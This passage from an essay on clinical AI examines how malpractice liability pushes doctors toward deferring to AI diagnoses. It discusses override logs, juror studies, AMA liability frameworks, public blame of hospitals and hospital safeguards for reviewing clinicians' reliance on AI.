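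Tobia and colleagues split liability risk into the chance that a decision causes harm and the chance that a jury then blames the doctor. These two probabilities can be used to estimate when a doctor who thinks only about lawsuits would follow advice they doubt.

Suppose an AI suggests pneumonia, the doctor suspects heart failure, and exactly one of them is right. Either mistake would do equal harm and be equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. Call the doctor's estimate of the chance that the AI is right p. As a rough guide, the brain bleed figures suggest that the doctor would lose 72.9% of lawsuits after wrongly overruling the AI, and 50% after wrongly agreeing with it. Following the AI is then legally safer when

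p × 72.9% > (1 − p) × 50%

which is true whenever p is above 41%. A doctor who gives the AI a 45% chance of being right thinks it is probably wrong, and the patient would be better off if the doctor overruled it. But the doctor's legal exposure is 33% after overruling the AI and 28% after following it.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates hardly changes this threshold. With the corresponding figures of 48.8% and 34%, the threshold is still 41%, because the information helps both the doctor who agreed with the AI and the one who disagreed. Disclosing error rates can therefore make an individual trial fairer without removing doctors' incentive to defer to the AI.

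For mistakes of equal weight, fear changes the decision only when p is between 41% and 50%. The range is much wider when one mistake is far more likely to lead to a lawsuit. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flagged brain bleed may be sued over brain damage, whereas few patients sue over the unnecessary scan ordered when a radiologist accepts a false flag. The legally safest policy is then to follow up nearly every flag, even those the radiologist is almost certain are false. Grayson Baird of Brown University makes a similar point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that this caution causes patients anxiety and extra tests.

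If wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it would be equally serious, a doctor who is nearly sure that the AI is wrong has little legal reason to follow it. Fear of liability matters most when the doctor is unsure, which is also when a hospital most needs the doctor's own judgement.

### A logged override in court

Suppose the 74-year-old in the earlier example had pneumonia after all. The doctor enters "heart failure", sees the AI's "pneumonia, 81%", keeps the original diagnosis and withholds antibiotics. The patient deteriorates and sues. Peer review privilege may protect what colleagues later wrote about the case, but the patient's lawyer may well obtain the log. Without the log, the case would be an ordinary misdiagnosis, but the lawyer can use it to show the jury that the right answer was on the screen at 14:07 and ask why the doctor ignored it.

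The same log could help the defence if it shows that the doctor opened the blood test after seeing the AI's answer, found support for heart failure and recorded a reason for disagreeing. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, recommends logging overrides with a brief reason, along with the model's version, output and stated uncertainty, so that reviewers and courts can reconstruct the decision. A hospital could also log how often the tool is wrong in similar patients. However, if the hospital requires a written reason only for overrides, accepting the AI's answer will involve less paperwork as well as less legal risk.

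Recording an initial judgement may protect doctors who disagree with the AI. Penn State describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions of the case, but nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

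AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that reading a scan twice may take longer and that the hoped-for reduction in automation bias is still theoretical. AJMC (2026) points out that the experiment does not show whether a double read would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

A recorded initial judgement can also harm a doctor in court. In the original version of the pneumonia case, the log would show that the doctor abandoned the right diagnosis and never opened the blood test. The juror studies did not vary whether the doctor had looked at the contrary evidence before accepting the AI's answer, so we can learn little from them about that situation. A jury that knows about the unopened test may have little sympathy for a doctor who followed the software. If doctors came to expect this, a log could lead them to look at the evidence, but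 also to keep their initial judgement vague.

### Sharing responsibility

The American Medical Association wants to reduce the share of liability that falls on physicians. Its October 2026 framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the argument behind the framework, which is that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when they control little of how the AI is developed and deployed. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can shift the cost of a legal claim to another party.

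Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, explains that under the association's separate framework for AI agents, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent harm. In the pneumonia case, the doctor controlled whether to open the blood test. The hospital could have arranged for the result to appear beside the AI's answer, and the vendor may have known that the tool often confuses the two conditions. An adequate log would help a court establish all of this, which could lead it to divide the blame among the three parties or to place most of it on the doctor.

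This principle also creates a risk for the hospital. Once its own figures show that doctors rarely check a tool's answers, the hospital knows about the danger, and a patient's lawyer could argue that it failed to act. Hospital lawyers might therefore advise against measuring overreliance at all. A better response is to measure it only when a committee has the power to act on the result and a deadline for doing so.

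On 9 November 2026, the association went further by committing to advocate laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also holds that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Such laws would counter the pressure to defer to AI that the juror studies found. But protecting doctors fully when they reject advice and not at all when they accept it would reverse the incentive and could increase underreliance. Protecting doctors who can show that they weighed the AI's answer against the evidence would give them less reason to favour accepting or rejecting it.

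None of this is law yet, and the association represents physicians, who would benefit from it. By contrast, KFF reports that California enacted a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI. This puts a duty on the hospital as well as the doctor.

### Whom the public blames

Hospitals have their own reasons to care whether doctors really check AI output. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people, mostly from Britain, judged a hospital after a patient came to harm. The 299 participants in the first experiment held the hospital most responsible when an AI had acted alone, less when a physician and an AI had worked together, and least when a physician had acted alone.

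The second experiment, with 602 participants, compared three kinds of collaboration. Higher scores mean that participants assigned the hospital more responsibility or thought a complaint or legal action was more likely.

| Who provided the care | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Physician and AI, autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
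| Physician and AI, sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Physician and AI, interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Interactive collaboration, in which the physician engaged actively with the AI, significantly reduced blame and complaints compared with AI alone, bringing both close to the level for a physician alone. Legal action also seemed less likely, but that difference was not statistically significant (P = .068). Involving a physician without this active engagement made no detectable difference.

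The Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, concludes that physicians' oversight should be visible and meaningful. A signature under an AI's answer would make oversight visible but not very meaningful. A log of the doctor's initial judgement and the results they opened could show patients real involvement, but only if the hospital is willing to share it. The participants were imagining how they would react, and patients who have been injured may care more about an honest explanation or the cost of further treatment than about how the doctor worked with the software.

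### Testing the safeguards

Hospitals can try to protect clinicians' trust with four safeguards. No trial has tested any of them with clinical AI, but earlier evidence and the law show where each is likely to fail.

Under a non-punitive policy, the hospital promises not to discipline clinicians for honest mistakes that a log or review reveals. It loses little by this, since individual overreliance rates are usually too uncertain to justify discipline. Participation rose at one radiology department after it stopped scoring its peer reviews, which suggests that people share more when they aren't scored.

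The promise must have exceptions, such as for falsifying an initial judgement, and the hospital should list them in advance, because clinicians will otherwise assume the worst. The promise also cannot bind a court or a licensing board, so a hospital that tells doctors the log "will never be used against them" could lose their trust at the first lawsuit. Doctors should still have to explain their decisions, because having to do so might improve checking. A colleague can ask why a doctor left the blood test unopened without putting the doctor's job at risk.

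To separate learning from discipline, reviewers keep their notes away from the managers who decide on promotion, contracts and complaints. This works until a reviewer finds a doctor who is dangerous to patients, so the hospital needs a written rule for that situation. For example, reviewers could report an immediate risk, and managers could then investigate using the chart instead of the reviewers' notes. In a small department, the head may be both reviewer and manager, so the reviewer should come from elsewhere. Even without access to the notes, managers may still be able to open the underlying log for other reasons. Limiting who can search it by clinician's name, and logging those searches, would make the separation more credible.

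Clinicians can see the log entries about them and add corrections. A doctor who learned a blood test result by phone could say so before anyone concludes that they ignored it. Access also lets doctors see how often they were right to overrule the AI, which may matter to those who feel that the software diminishes their expertise. The figures should be accompanied by a conversation about a few cases, because figures alone may discourage those who most need to improve, as may have happened in Kenya.

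Reviewers should examine cases where clinicians rejected correct AI advice as well as cases where they accepted AI errors. If reviewers ask only about accepted errors, doctors can avoid questions by rejecting more of the AI's advice. This would not necessarily offset the legal pressure to accept it. A radiologist could follow every AI flag for fear of a lawsuit and distrust every all-clear for fear of the reviewers, and would then order many unnecessary scans. Reviewing both kinds of mistake gives doctors a reason to look at the evidence in each case. Reviewers should also include some correct overrides, so that the disagreements with the AI under review are not all mistakes.

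A hospital could test these safeguards by introducing them in randomly chosen departments while keeping the same log everywhere. It should compare how often doctors report AI errors voluntarily, how accurate their initial judgements are, and how often they overrule the AI when it is wrong and when it is right. Satisfaction surveys would not be enough, because clinicians may like a system in which nobody asks them anything. An anonymous survey could ask whether they ask chatbots clinical questions that the hospital does not log.
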